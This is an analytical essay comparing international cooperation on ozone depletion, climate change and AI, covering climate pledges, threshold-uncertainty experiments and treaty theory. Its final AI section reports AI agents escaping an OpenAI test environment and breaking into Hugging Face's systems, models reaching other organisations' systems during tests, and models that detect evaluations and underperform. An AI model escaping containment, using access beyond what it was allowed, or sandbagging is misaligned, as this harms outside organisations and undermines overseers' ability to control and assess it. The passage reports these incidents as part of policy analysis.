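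UNEP judged in 2025 that seven members of the G20, a group of large economies, would probably meet their 2030 targets with existing policies. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* describes another nine as likely to fall short, including Brazil, Canada, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Britain. Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* more cautiously calls the nine "off track or uncertain". Britain had promised a 68% cut from 1990 levels, so it could miss its target and still cut emissions far more than a country that met an easy one.

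### How much the American exit adds

Anne Olhoff, the UNEP report's lead author, said the change in American policy would probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100. UNEP relied on data from Climate Action Tracker, which estimates the unrounded effect of removing the American targets at 0.06–0.07°C.

The American exit accounts for 7–12% of the 0.8–0.9°C that results from weak pledges. Roughly nine-tenths of the shortfall would therefore exist even if the United States had kept its pledge, and most of it comes from governments that accept the IPCC's main findings.

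The exit also changed how the shortfall is divided between unmet pledges and weak ones. The United States had not been on course to meet its pledge, so in the earlier projections its excess emissions counted as a failure to meet that pledge. Once it withdrew the pledge, the same emissions counted as a lack of ambition. This helps explain why the gap between pledges and policies narrowed between the two reports, although the world was no closer to solving the problem.

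Rejection of the science may not explain even all of the 0.1°C, because the official reasons for leaving were mostly cost and fairness. But the administration did object to UNEP's assessment. In e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, recalls that the US government asked UNEP to remove data about the country from the 2025 report, which UNEP refused to do.

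The true effect could also be larger than 0.1°C. Johan Rockström, a climate scientist in Germany, argues in Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) that other countries make less effort when the United States does little. His argument is plausible, but the decline in ambition is hard to measure. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, though the increase was only about 0.2% of total world emissions.

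### What goes with a stronger pledge

Comparing the ambition of pledges requires a judgement about fairness. In *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges* (2018), Yann Robiou du Pont and Malte Meinshausen measured a pledge's ambition by how much the planet would warm if every country were equally ambitious, with each country using the definition of fairness that suited it best. The warming was 2.6°C for India's pledge, 3.2°C for the European Union's, 4°C for the American one and over 5.1°C for China's. A ranking by percentage cuts would look very different, since India had promised no cut in its total emissions.

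In *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (2020), Vegard Tørstad, Håkon Sælen and Live Standal Bøyum used regression analysis to look for national traits that predict ambition. More democratic countries and those more vulnerable to climate change made stronger pledges, while countries with a higher GDP or more income from coal made weaker ones. The results for vulnerability and coal roughly fit Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory of national interests. *Climate ambition explained*, the machine-learning study described earlier, likewise found that income from oil and gas was among the best predictors.

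Public belief in climate change seems to matter for policy, although it is not among the predictors that Tørstad and colleagues identify. In *Political Economy Determinants of Carbon Pricing* (2020), Sebastian Levi, Christian Flachsland and Michael Jakob compared carbon prices in 262 countries and regions and found that good governance and public attitudes to climate change were associated with higher prices. A carbon price is a better test of commitment than a pledge, because people have to pay it. But governments that take climate change seriously may also persuade their citizens to do so, which makes it hard to tell whether the public attitudes or the policy came first.

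A lack of public concern cannot explain weak pledges everywhere. Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed about 130,000 people in 125 countries for a 2024 study in *Nature Climate Change*. They found that 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income. But respondents did not have to pay anything, and people may want action without wanting higher fuel taxes.

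### Why a government that believes the science might hold back

Free-riding would lead a government to pledge too little, though not necessarily nothing. The Biden administration estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $190 of damage worldwide. A country that suffers a tenth of this damage gains $19 from cutting a tonne, so if it considers only itself, it will stop at cuts that cost $19 a tonne. A country that suffers 0.5% of the damage will stop at 95 cents.

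If this were the whole explanation, large economies should make the strongest pledges, because they capture more of the benefit of their own cuts. Tørstad and colleagues found that countries with a higher GDP tended to make less ambitious pledges. That is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but researchers often hold rich countries to a higher standard when they measure ambition, which could produce the same result.

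Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged the free-riding explanation more directly in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that governments worried about free-riders would make their own efforts depend on those of others, but many adopted climate policies without waiting for other countries and carried on after the United States rejected Kyoto. Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that a free-rider has no reason to respond to what others do. This is true in a prisoner's dilemma, so the behaviour Aklin and Mildenberger describe does not rule out free-riding.

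Their alternative is that climate policy depends on a fight within each country between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. On this view, countries with powerful coal, oil or gas industries should pledge less, even when they are vulnerable to warming. The studies of ambition support this prediction but cannot show that lobbying is the reason, because a country that gets much of its income from coal has influential mining companies and would also find emissions cuts unusually expensive.

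Short electoral terms give politicians a reason to promise large cuts for a date after they have left office. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming falls from 2.6°C to 2.1°C when it adds long-term targets to those for 2030 and 2035, so much of the promised effort lies in the distant future. But elections cannot be the only reason, because China and Saudi Arabia also have long-term targets and their leaders do not face competitive national elections.

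Democracies also make stronger pledges on average, whereas they would make weaker ones if elections were the main obstacle. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracy had a clear positive effect on political commitments to tackle climate change but an ambiguous effect on emissions. Jared Finnegan later found that governments in rich democracies were more willing to raise fuel taxes when they faced less electoral competition. Elections therefore seem to discourage costly measures more than they discourage pledges.

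Governments in poorer countries may want to cut emissions but be unable to afford it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has spoken of their "crippling capital costs", which matter because most of the cost of a solar plant comes before it produces any power. Repaying a $1 million loan over 25 years costs about $64,000 a year at 4% interest and $127,000 at 12%, so the same panels can cost twice as much in a country where lenders see more risk.

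Money is probably not the main obstacle, because the pledges that depend on aid seem to add little to the unconditional ones. UNEP puts the total cut by 2035 at 11% to 15%, and the higher figure probably includes the conditional pledges. If so, the aid that poorer countries have asked for would deliver about 4 of the missing 34 percentage points. These countries might promise more if they expected generous help, but a lack of money cannot explain weak pledges from rich countries. The G20 countries, many of them rich, produce about three-quarters of the world's emissions.

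Finally, some governments may say they accept the science but not believe it. A government that privately doubted the danger would make a weak pledge, but so would one that believed in it and wanted others to pay. A government's preparations at home can help distinguish the two.

Russia's 2020 pledge limited its emissions in 2030 to 70% of the 1990 level, but emissions were already well below that, so the pledge required no cut. Around the same time, the government adopted a national climate adaptation plan that covered both reducing the damage and taking advantage of warmer weather. Russian officials evidently expected the planet to warm and saw some benefit in it for their country.

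## Whether removing uncertainty about a risk raises contributions

Governments deciding what to pledge do not know exactly how much harm warming would do. Nor do they know how much warming it would take to set off an abrupt change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It seems natural that they would do more if scientists could settle either question. But Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that states can work together to avoid a catastrophe without knowing how bad it would be, while they usually fail if they do not know where its threshold lies. (A threshold here is a level of pollution or effort beyond which harm changes abruptly.)

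### A game with a known threshold

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell use a game in which five players start with 40 tokens each. In each of ten rounds, players can contribute 0, 2 or 4 tokens to a shared account. If the account reaches a threshold by the end, they keep all their remaining tokens; otherwise, they each lose 90% of them. Either way, they don't get their contributions back.

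Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 100, and four of the players each give 20 tokens. If the fifth also gives 20, the group succeeds and that player keeps 20. If the fifth gives 18, the total is 98, and the player ends up with a tenth of 22 tokens, or 2.2. Giving nothing would leave the player with 4. The fifth player therefore does far better by giving 20 than by giving less.

The game is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, but the group can still fail. If the other four give nothing, the fifth cannot reach 100 alone and should give nothing too. The players need assurance that everyone will contribute, which a treaty can provide. The treaty needs no penalties, because the threat of catastrophe is enough to deter players from withholding their share.

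Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes very little. If players might lose anything from 80% to 100% of their tokens, a player who gives 18 keeps between 0 and 4.4. The average is still 2.2, which is much worse than 20.

### When nobody knows the threshold

Now let a computer pick the threshold after the last round, with every number from 50 to 150 equally likely. If all five players give 20, their total of 100 has a 50% chance of being enough. Each player can expect to keep

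20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 11

If one player gives 18, the chance of success falls to 48%, and that player can expect

22 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.1) ≈ 11.7

A player now gains by shirking, because withholding two tokens only makes failure slightly more likely, whereas it used to turn certain success into certain failure. The other four players bear most of the harm. They lose about 0.36 tokens each on average, or 1.4 in total, which is twice what the shirker gains.

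The same reasoning predicts how much a group will give. If Q is the group's total, the average share of their remaining tokens that players keep is

0.1 + 0.9 × (Q − 50)/100 = 0.009 × (Q − 38.89)

Players who act together have 200 tokens between them, so they should choose Q to make (200 − Q) × (Q − 38.89) as large as possible. This product is zero when Q is 200 or 38.89 and is largest halfway between:

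Q = ½ × (200 + 38.89) = 119.44

A player acting alone cares only about their own remaining tokens. If they give q, they want to make (40 − q) × (Q − 38.89) as large as possible. Each extra token lowers the first bracket by 1 and raises the second by 1, so they stop when the brackets are equal. If all five give the same amount, q is Q/5, and

40 − Q/5 = Q − 38.89

Q = 5/6 × 78.89 = 65.74

Players who act together have a 69% chance of success and can expect to keep about 12 tokens each, compared with a 16% chance and six or seven tokens if they act alone. Relative to a known threshold of 100, uncertainty about the threshold gives the group a reason to contribute more but leads self-interested players to contribute less.

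Barrett finds the same pattern in a model closer to the climate talks, where every cut also reduces gradual damage and each further cut costs more than the last. In his example, twenty countries must together cut 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. Making these cuts is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, but the countries can rely on coordination only if it would cost each at least 421.

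If the threshold could instead lie anywhere from 500 to 700, being safe would require 35 units from each country, and the group should make these cuts if the loss to each is at least 113. But the last unit costs a country 35, saves it 1 in gradual damage and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 200. No country would therefore do its full share unless its own loss would be at least 34 × 200, or 6,800. (Barrett's table gives 11,560, which seems too high for his own payoff formula, but either figure makes his point.)

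### Testing the theory on students

*Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews an influential early version of the game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran in 2008. Groups of six players with €40 each had to collect €120 between them without talking to each other. If they failed, they faced a set chance of losing all the money they had left. No group succeeded when this chance was 10%, one in ten succeeded when it was 50%, and half succeeded when it was 90%.

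These choices made sense. A player who gave a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each player could expect to keep €36 at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Under the rule p × D > c, a higher p made contributing worthwhile. Yet half the groups failed even at a risk of 90%, perhaps because the players could not plan together. In a later experiment with a 50% risk, letting players announce pledges raised the success rate from 50% to 70%.

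In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about the size of a loss and the threshold for avoiding it affected contributions by 400 students at the University of Magdeburg. The students played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Before buying, they could propose a group target and pledge an amount. Each chip bought earned every player in the group €0.05, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. In other versions, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

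| What players did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Of the twenty groups that did not know the threshold, sixteen gave too little to have any chance of reaching it. Players who were uncertain only about the threshold proposed higher targets than players who knew everything (an average of 166 chips compared with 152) but gave about half as much. Of these players, 82% gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of players who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

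Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains why governments agree on a temperature limit and then promise too little to meet it. The resemblance is real, but lobbying, short electoral terms and ordinary free-riding would also produce such a gap.

### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The theory also predicts how precisely players need to know the threshold. One of the €1 chips earns its buyer €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/R. Buying it is worthwhile if

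15/R > 0.95

which means that R must be less than 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this by adding three narrower ranges to their earlier results, for a total of 500 students:

| Threshold | Prediction | Groups sure of avoiding catastrophe | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Success | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
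| 145–155 | Success | 4 of 10 | 153.5 |
| 140–160 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 117.4 |
| 135–165 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 112.9 |
| 100–200 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |

With a range of 145–155, the six groups that were not sure of success still had a 30% to 80% chance of it. When the range was twice as wide, at 140–160, no group reached even 140, so every group was certain to fail.

Average contributions changed more gradually. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 raised them by about half, though not by enough to prevent the catastrophe. In the real climate, that extra effort would still help, because each tonne of emissions avoided reduces the damage even if the world crosses a threshold. The theory also wrongly predicted that players would give nothing in the last three rows, so it predicts which groups fail much better than how much people give.

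Groups seem to contribute more when they face a catastrophic threshold than when they face none, even if they don't know where the threshold is. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups gave 49 chips on average when they faced only gradual damage, and 77 when they also faced a catastrophe with an unknown threshold. Scientists who warn of a tipping point they cannot locate may therefore still increase contributions.

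### Warnings that arrive partway through

Scientists may be able to detect some thresholds as the climate approaches them. A system near a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so a slowing recovery can be a warning. Barrett cautions that this method can miss real thresholds and raise false alarms. It also works only close to the threshold, when avoiding it would require fast and expensive emissions cuts.

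*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of early warnings on 240 members of a university community in Western Australia. They played ten rounds in groups of six, and each player had $40. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, two sets of groups received a surprise announcement that narrowed the range by 70% or 90%.

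| Information about the threshold | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average group total |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | 90% | $119 |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% | $101 |
| Narrowed by 70%, to $84–156 | 40% | $109 |
| Narrowed by 90%, to $108–132 | 70% | $124 |

Cutting the uncertainty by 70% had no clear effect. Cutting it by 90% more than doubled the success rate, but with only ten groups in each condition, a difference this large would arise by chance in nearly one experiment out of five. The evidence on contributions is stronger, because groups with the precise warning gave significantly more in the last five rounds than groups with no warning.

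Even the groups with the precise warning took a large risk. A total of $132, or $22 per player, would have made them safe, but most aimed for about $120, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups reached $132.

In a later experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues used the five-player game described earlier to test what happens when a warning also reveals that the danger is closer than people thought. They recruited 750 people online, with 25 groups playing each of six versions. In two versions, groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. A higher threshold means that players must contribute more to stay safe. The researchers loosely compare this to a government aiming for 2°C and then learning that the real limit is nearer 1.5°C.

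| Information about the threshold | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | Not compared |
| 50–150 | 80% | Not compared |
| 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

Both warnings sharply raised contributions in the second half of the game. But groups that received a warning were not statistically significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start.

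Part of the reason is that the rules allowed a group to give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had given 60 by then needed 90 more to reach 150, which was almost the maximum. It would have needed 105 more to be safe against a threshold as high as 165, but the rules made that impossible. A late warning can therefore fail even if everyone believes it, much as a government that starts cutting emissions in 2040 cannot recover the years it has lost.

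Certainty was also not enough when the threshold was high. With a known threshold of 150, success left each player with only 10 tokens, compared with 20 when the threshold was 100 and 4 if nobody gave anything. Players therefore had less to gain from cooperating and more to lose if they gave 30 tokens and someone else held back. Only 64% of these groups succeeded, so scientific precision seems to help least when the most effort is needed.

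### A missing effect

The experiment also did not reproduce the best-known result in this research. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 gave no less than groups that knew it was 100. They were somewhat less likely to reach 100, but this difference was only marginally significant.

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that the range was narrower than in earlier games, such as the $0–240 range in their previous study. With a range of 50–150, the best total for the group is 119.44, which is more than 100, so uncertainty gives players no reason to contribute less if they cooperate despite the temptation to shirk. These groups roughly did so, whereas purely self-interested players would have given about 66 in total.

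This weakens the claim that cooperation collapses whenever the threshold is uncertain. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment contributed only once. In the ten-round games, players could see whether others were keeping their promises and respond, and uncertainty harmed cooperation less. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so the ten-round games are probably the better guide. But even the best total, 119.44, leaves a 31% chance of disaster.

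### When better information makes treaties worse

In these experiments, more precise information helped or made little difference, but models of how states form treaties suggest that it can also do harm. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, show that several states can expect to lose from free information when they respond both to it and to each other. A single decision-maker can never expect to lose from free information, since they can always ignore it.

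In an example with the same structure as their model, twenty identical countries can each make a cut that costs 10. Each cut gives every country a benefit that is equally likely to be 1.1 or 5.1, with an average of 3.1. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty, and the members then cut only if cutting benefits them as a group.

If no country knows the true benefit, the treaty will have four members. Four cuts give each member 12.4 at a cost of 10, but three would give only 9.3. No member leaves, because the other three would then stop cutting, and no other country joins, because the four will cut anyway. If countries learn the true benefit before joining, ten will join if it is 1.1 but only two if it is 5.1.

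| | Members | Net gain to all twenty countries |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 4 | 208 on average |
| Countries learn the benefit is 1.1 | 10 | 120 |
| Countries learn the benefit is 5.1 | 2 | 184 |

Learning raises the average membership from four to six, but lowers the average gain from 208 to 152. The treaty has the fewest members when cuts are worth most, because a few countries then find it worthwhile to cut without the others, who can free-ride. Kolstad and Ulph likewise find that learning tends to increase membership but generally reduces welfare, with exceptions that include some cases where countries learn the truth only after joining.

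The countries in that example are all alike. When countries differ, information can cause a different problem by revealing which of them would lose from a treaty. A treaty might cost each of three countries 10 and bring them benefits of 25, 15 and 5. Before they know which country will get which benefit, each expects 15 and has reason to sign. Once they know, the country that gets 5 will refuse. In a 1998 model by Na and Shin, which Kolstad and Ulph describe, all three countries join if they decide before learning who benefits most, but at most two join if they learn first.

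The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1994 that uncertainty makes agreement easier because negotiating positions have not yet hardened. On this view, governments should sign early, while much is still uncertain. The economist Richard Cooper had argued in 1989 that countries will agree to solve a shared problem only once they have settled most of the uncertainty.

In *Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) treat harm from learning as the exception. Better information helps governments choose the right level of cuts, and this can outweigh the strategic problems. Payments between members can also solve the problem of winners and losers. If the country that gets 25 pays 6 to the one that gets 5, all three gain from the treaty. With such payments, differences between countries can even help, because those with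 most to gain can pay others to take part.

Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, also reach much more positive conclusions about learning, using a climate model that includes differing regions and payments between them. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2013) find that learning can help when governments are only mildly averse to risk, but does harm when they are more averse.

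The theory suggests that forecasts of each country's losses will be most useful if they are combined with financial transfers, and it does not show that governments would be better off without climate science. The Montreal Protocol's fund made such transfers, but rich and poor countries still disagree about how much climate finance is due.

An experiment by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, reviewed by Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, shows that much may depend on the richest members. Groups of six equal players succeeded 88% of the time. Groups of two rich and four poor players succeeded 75% of the time when the rich faced the greater risk of loss, but only 13% when the poor did. Climate change looks more like the case in which the poor face the greater risk, since many of the most exposed countries are poor.

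### What players can show about states

In these experiments, researchers can assign groups at random to different information and keep everything else the same, so they can be fairly confident that the information caused the difference in giving. This is harder to establish from the history of treaties, because a new scientific finding may arrive at the same time as a cheaper technology or a change of government. The games also show that ordinary people respond to the incentives in Barrett's theory, which might otherwise have seemed too subtle to affect behaviour.

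The numbers do not carry over to climate policy. Hurlstone and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether giving half or three-quarters of one's tokens resembles the effort needed to stay below 2°C or 1.5°C. Nor does anyone know whether a range of 100 tokens matches the uncertainty that governments face. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the critical level of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million. The level in 2025 was already inside that range, so the world may have crossed this threshold without knowing it.

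The players also had no reason to doubt what the researchers told them. Everyone in a group received the same range at the same moment and knew that every number in it was equally likely. The experiments therefore test how people act once they share a belief. They do not show whether a government would accept a warning from foreign scientists, or whether voters would accept one from their own government.

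Cooperation is probably harder for states than for the student players, who each decide alone, pay the cost and suffer the loss within the same session. A government has to win over ministers, companies and voters, and much of the harm from its decision may fall on people in other countries or not yet born. But governments also have experienced negotiators, years to build trust and ways of influencing each other that the players lacked.

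Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions because these can make joining a treaty worthwhile even when nobody knows the threshold. The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members made joining worthwhile even though the Antarctic ozone hole had surprised scientists and its cause was still disputed.

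## Which of these conditions hold for artificial intelligence

Some researchers and officials hope that governments can deal with dangerous AI as they dealt with CFCs. Ten conditions seem to have helped states agree about ozone depletion or act on it, or would have helped with climate change. Two cases are too few to prove that any of the ten is necessary, so the table compares the problems without predicting what governments will do.

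| Condition | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm with an identifiable cause | Yes, by 1988 | Yes | Partly holds |
| A striking event | The Antarctic hole | No single one | Holds |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Partly holds |
| A cheap substitute | For sprays first, then for other uses | Increasingly | Does not hold |
| A leading state gains by acting alone | Yes, the United States | Not on Kyoto-era estimates | Partly holds |
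| Similar valuations of damage | Estimates differed, but benefits far exceeded costs | No | Does not hold |
| A threshold that scientists can locate | Only after the treaty | No | Does not hold |
| Low partisan division | Yes | Not since the 1990s | Holds for now |
| Compensation for those who lose | Yes, from 1990 | Disputed | Does not hold |
| An assessment body that the main powers accept | Yes | Yes, until the United States left | Partly holds |

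The judgments in this section mainly concern the most capable AI systems, which criminals could use for attacks and people could lose control of. Much of the evidence comes from a preliminary report that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July 2026. The General Assembly created the panel, a body of 40 experts, in August 2025.

### Measuring the harm and finding its cause

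Some harms from AI are easy to count. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Other harms, such as job losses, are hard to attribute to AI. The UN panel cites a study in which employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but it also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs or wages.

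Scientists have no standard measure of loss of control comparable to the Dobson unit for ozone. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Companies design most of the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may perform below their real ability. Atmospheric scientists did not have this problem, because measuring ozone does not change how chlorine destroys it.

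The striking event came in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests.

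The UN panel devoted its first short brief to the July incident. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a real system had combined a goal that people had not intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable.

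Two days after the brief came out, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The incident therefore got governments' attention quickly, much as the satellite maps of the ozone hole had.

Its cause is still disputed. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system did what its makers built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They want the law to hold the company liable and object to treating its conduct as a technical mystery.

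In 1986 scientists also agreed that there was an ozone hole but not on what caused it. An expedition with the right instruments settled that argument within about a year. More measurement is less likely to settle the dispute about the agents, because much of that dispute is about who is to blame. The two sides also disagree less about the facts than they seem to, since the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked.

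### Few producers but many copies

Few countries make advanced AI, according to the UN panel's figures. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. Single companies also dominate several steps in chip production. ASML of the Netherlands builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan makes the leading chips, and Nvidia of the United States designs them. The American and Chinese governments, with help from a few others, could therefore control most of the supply.

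But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the models. The panel lists such models from China, Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia and elsewhere. By July 2026, Chinese ones were good enough to set off what *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) calls a "bitter dispute" in the American AI industry over Kimi K3 and its rivals.

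Open weights let a hospital keep its data on its own computers, or a small company adapt a model to a local language. They also let a criminal remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. Making new CFCs to smuggle after the phase-out required a factory, whereas anyone can copy an open model by downloading it. It is probably too late for governments to limit who has the current generation of models, though they could limit who trains the next.

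### No equivalent of HFC-134a

Some jobs have a substitute for dangerous AI, meaning a system that does most of the same work without the danger. The panel finds that systems built for a single task are easier to govern in high-stakes fields, and that regulators can assess a diagnostic tool under existing medical rules. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is useful to more than 3 million researchers and does not have to act on its own.

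Nobody has a safe replacement for general-purpose agents, though. Customers want them because they work for long periods without supervision, which also makes them hard to control. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, has founded an organisation to develop AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. Such AI would have to compete with agents that do much more. As with the early CFC substitutes, demand for a safer but less useful product may depend on regulation.

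### What a state gives up by acting alone

The EPA expected CFC controls to cost the United States $21 billion, or a little over $60 billion at today's prices. By 2026 a handful of leading AI companies had revenue of about $73 billion a year, up from about $2 billion in 2023, according to the panel's July report. Restrictions would not necessarily eliminate all of this revenue, since companies could keep selling the systems they already had. Even so, strict limits on AI would almost certainly cost far more than the ozone treaty did.

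This is a difference of kind as well as size. CFCs were a small part of Hoechst's business, and the company could sell other chemicals. For a company like OpenAI, the risky technology is the whole business, and the same ability often makes a model both valuable and dangerous. With help from AI, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker could use the same ability to break in. Fossil fuels are also very profitable, but coal buyers want energy, which they can get from other sources.

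A government must also consider what its rivals will do. Suppose a new kind of system would bring the United States gains of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing it 1,000 in damage. If nobody else could build the system, banning it would be worthwhile, because the expected damage of 100 exceeds the gains. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will build it anyway and create the same risk, an American ban averts expected damage of only 20, which is less than the gains it gives up. By contrast, each tonne of CFCs that the United States didn't emit meant a tonne less in the air unless someone else increased production.

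Bengio rejects the idea that such a race is unavoidable. According to Stanciuc, Bengio told the Security Council that the race was "the product of choices" by the companies, which had said they would slow down if they could. He added that they can. This is a good reply to companies in the same country, because their government could order them all to slow down together, but it is less convincing for rival states, which have no government above them.

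Precautions that require little sacrifice are easier to justify. Both companies in the July incident were American, so better security at American AI companies would protect other Americans regardless of what China did. The United States therefore has good reason to act alone in requiring careful testing, but probably not in giving up the technology.

Even narrower restrictions can harm a country's commercial interests. A commentary listed on Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence* page in mid-2026 argued that the Trump administration had hurt its own plans to sell American AI abroad by embargoing Anthropic's newest models.

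### Valuing a harm that nobody can forecast

Economists who argued about climate damage accepted the same physics, but AI experts also disagree about what will happen. According to the UN panel's September brief, which Tucker and colleagues quote, some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate of its likelihood exists. Forecasts of ordinary economic effects also vary widely. The panel cites estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, as well as a scenario in which machines take over nearly all work, output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply.

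The discount rate, which caused much of the disagreement over climate, may matter less for AI. If AI did $1 million of damage in ten years, that damage would be valued today at about $870,000 using Stern's rate and $585,000 using Nordhaus's, a much smaller gap than the fiftyfold one for damage a century away. The smaller gap does little to resolve disagreement about extinction, because the loss would include everyone who might have lived afterwards, and the answer could again depend on how much a person thinks those future people count.

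A government can act without valuing the damage precisely if the damage would clearly exceed the cost of preventing it, as the United States could on CFCs. Governments can't make that judgment about AI, because the potential gains they might give up by restricting it are also huge and uncertain.

### Thresholds and the pace of change

Several leading developers have set risk thresholds and begun to restrict models that exceed them. The panel points out that the developers define these thresholds themselves, with no standard test or outside check. Each threshold is only a company's rule about when to act. Nobody has found a level of ability at which the danger suddenly jumps, and there may not be one.

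In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, even slight uncertainty about the threshold made success less common. Scientists know far less about where any threshold for AI lies than those players knew about theirs. If the theory is right, governments may agree that some level of AI ability is dangerous, but each may still hope to stop just short of it or leave it to others to stop.

The speed of change makes all of this harder. One measure of an agent's ability is how long a person would take to do the software tasks it can complete. The panel cites a study in which this measure doubled every four to seven months. At that pace it would grow three- to eightfold in a year, and more than a thousandfold during a six-year IPCC cycle. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but an assessment that took six years would probably describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

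Ozone scientists had much more time than scientists assessing AI have. CFCs built up over decades, so a government could still rely on most of *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* when it negotiated two years later. For AI, the UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they decide but may get it too late to act.

The panel responds by publishing every year and issuing briefs in between. Its brief on the July incident came out in about two months, which is very fast for a UN body, though it was unedited. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. At this speed, the panel could more easily make a mistake like the IPCC's claim about Himalayan glaciers, and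 such a mistake could do it more harm because it is new and has not yet earned governments' trust.

### American parties and losers elsewhere

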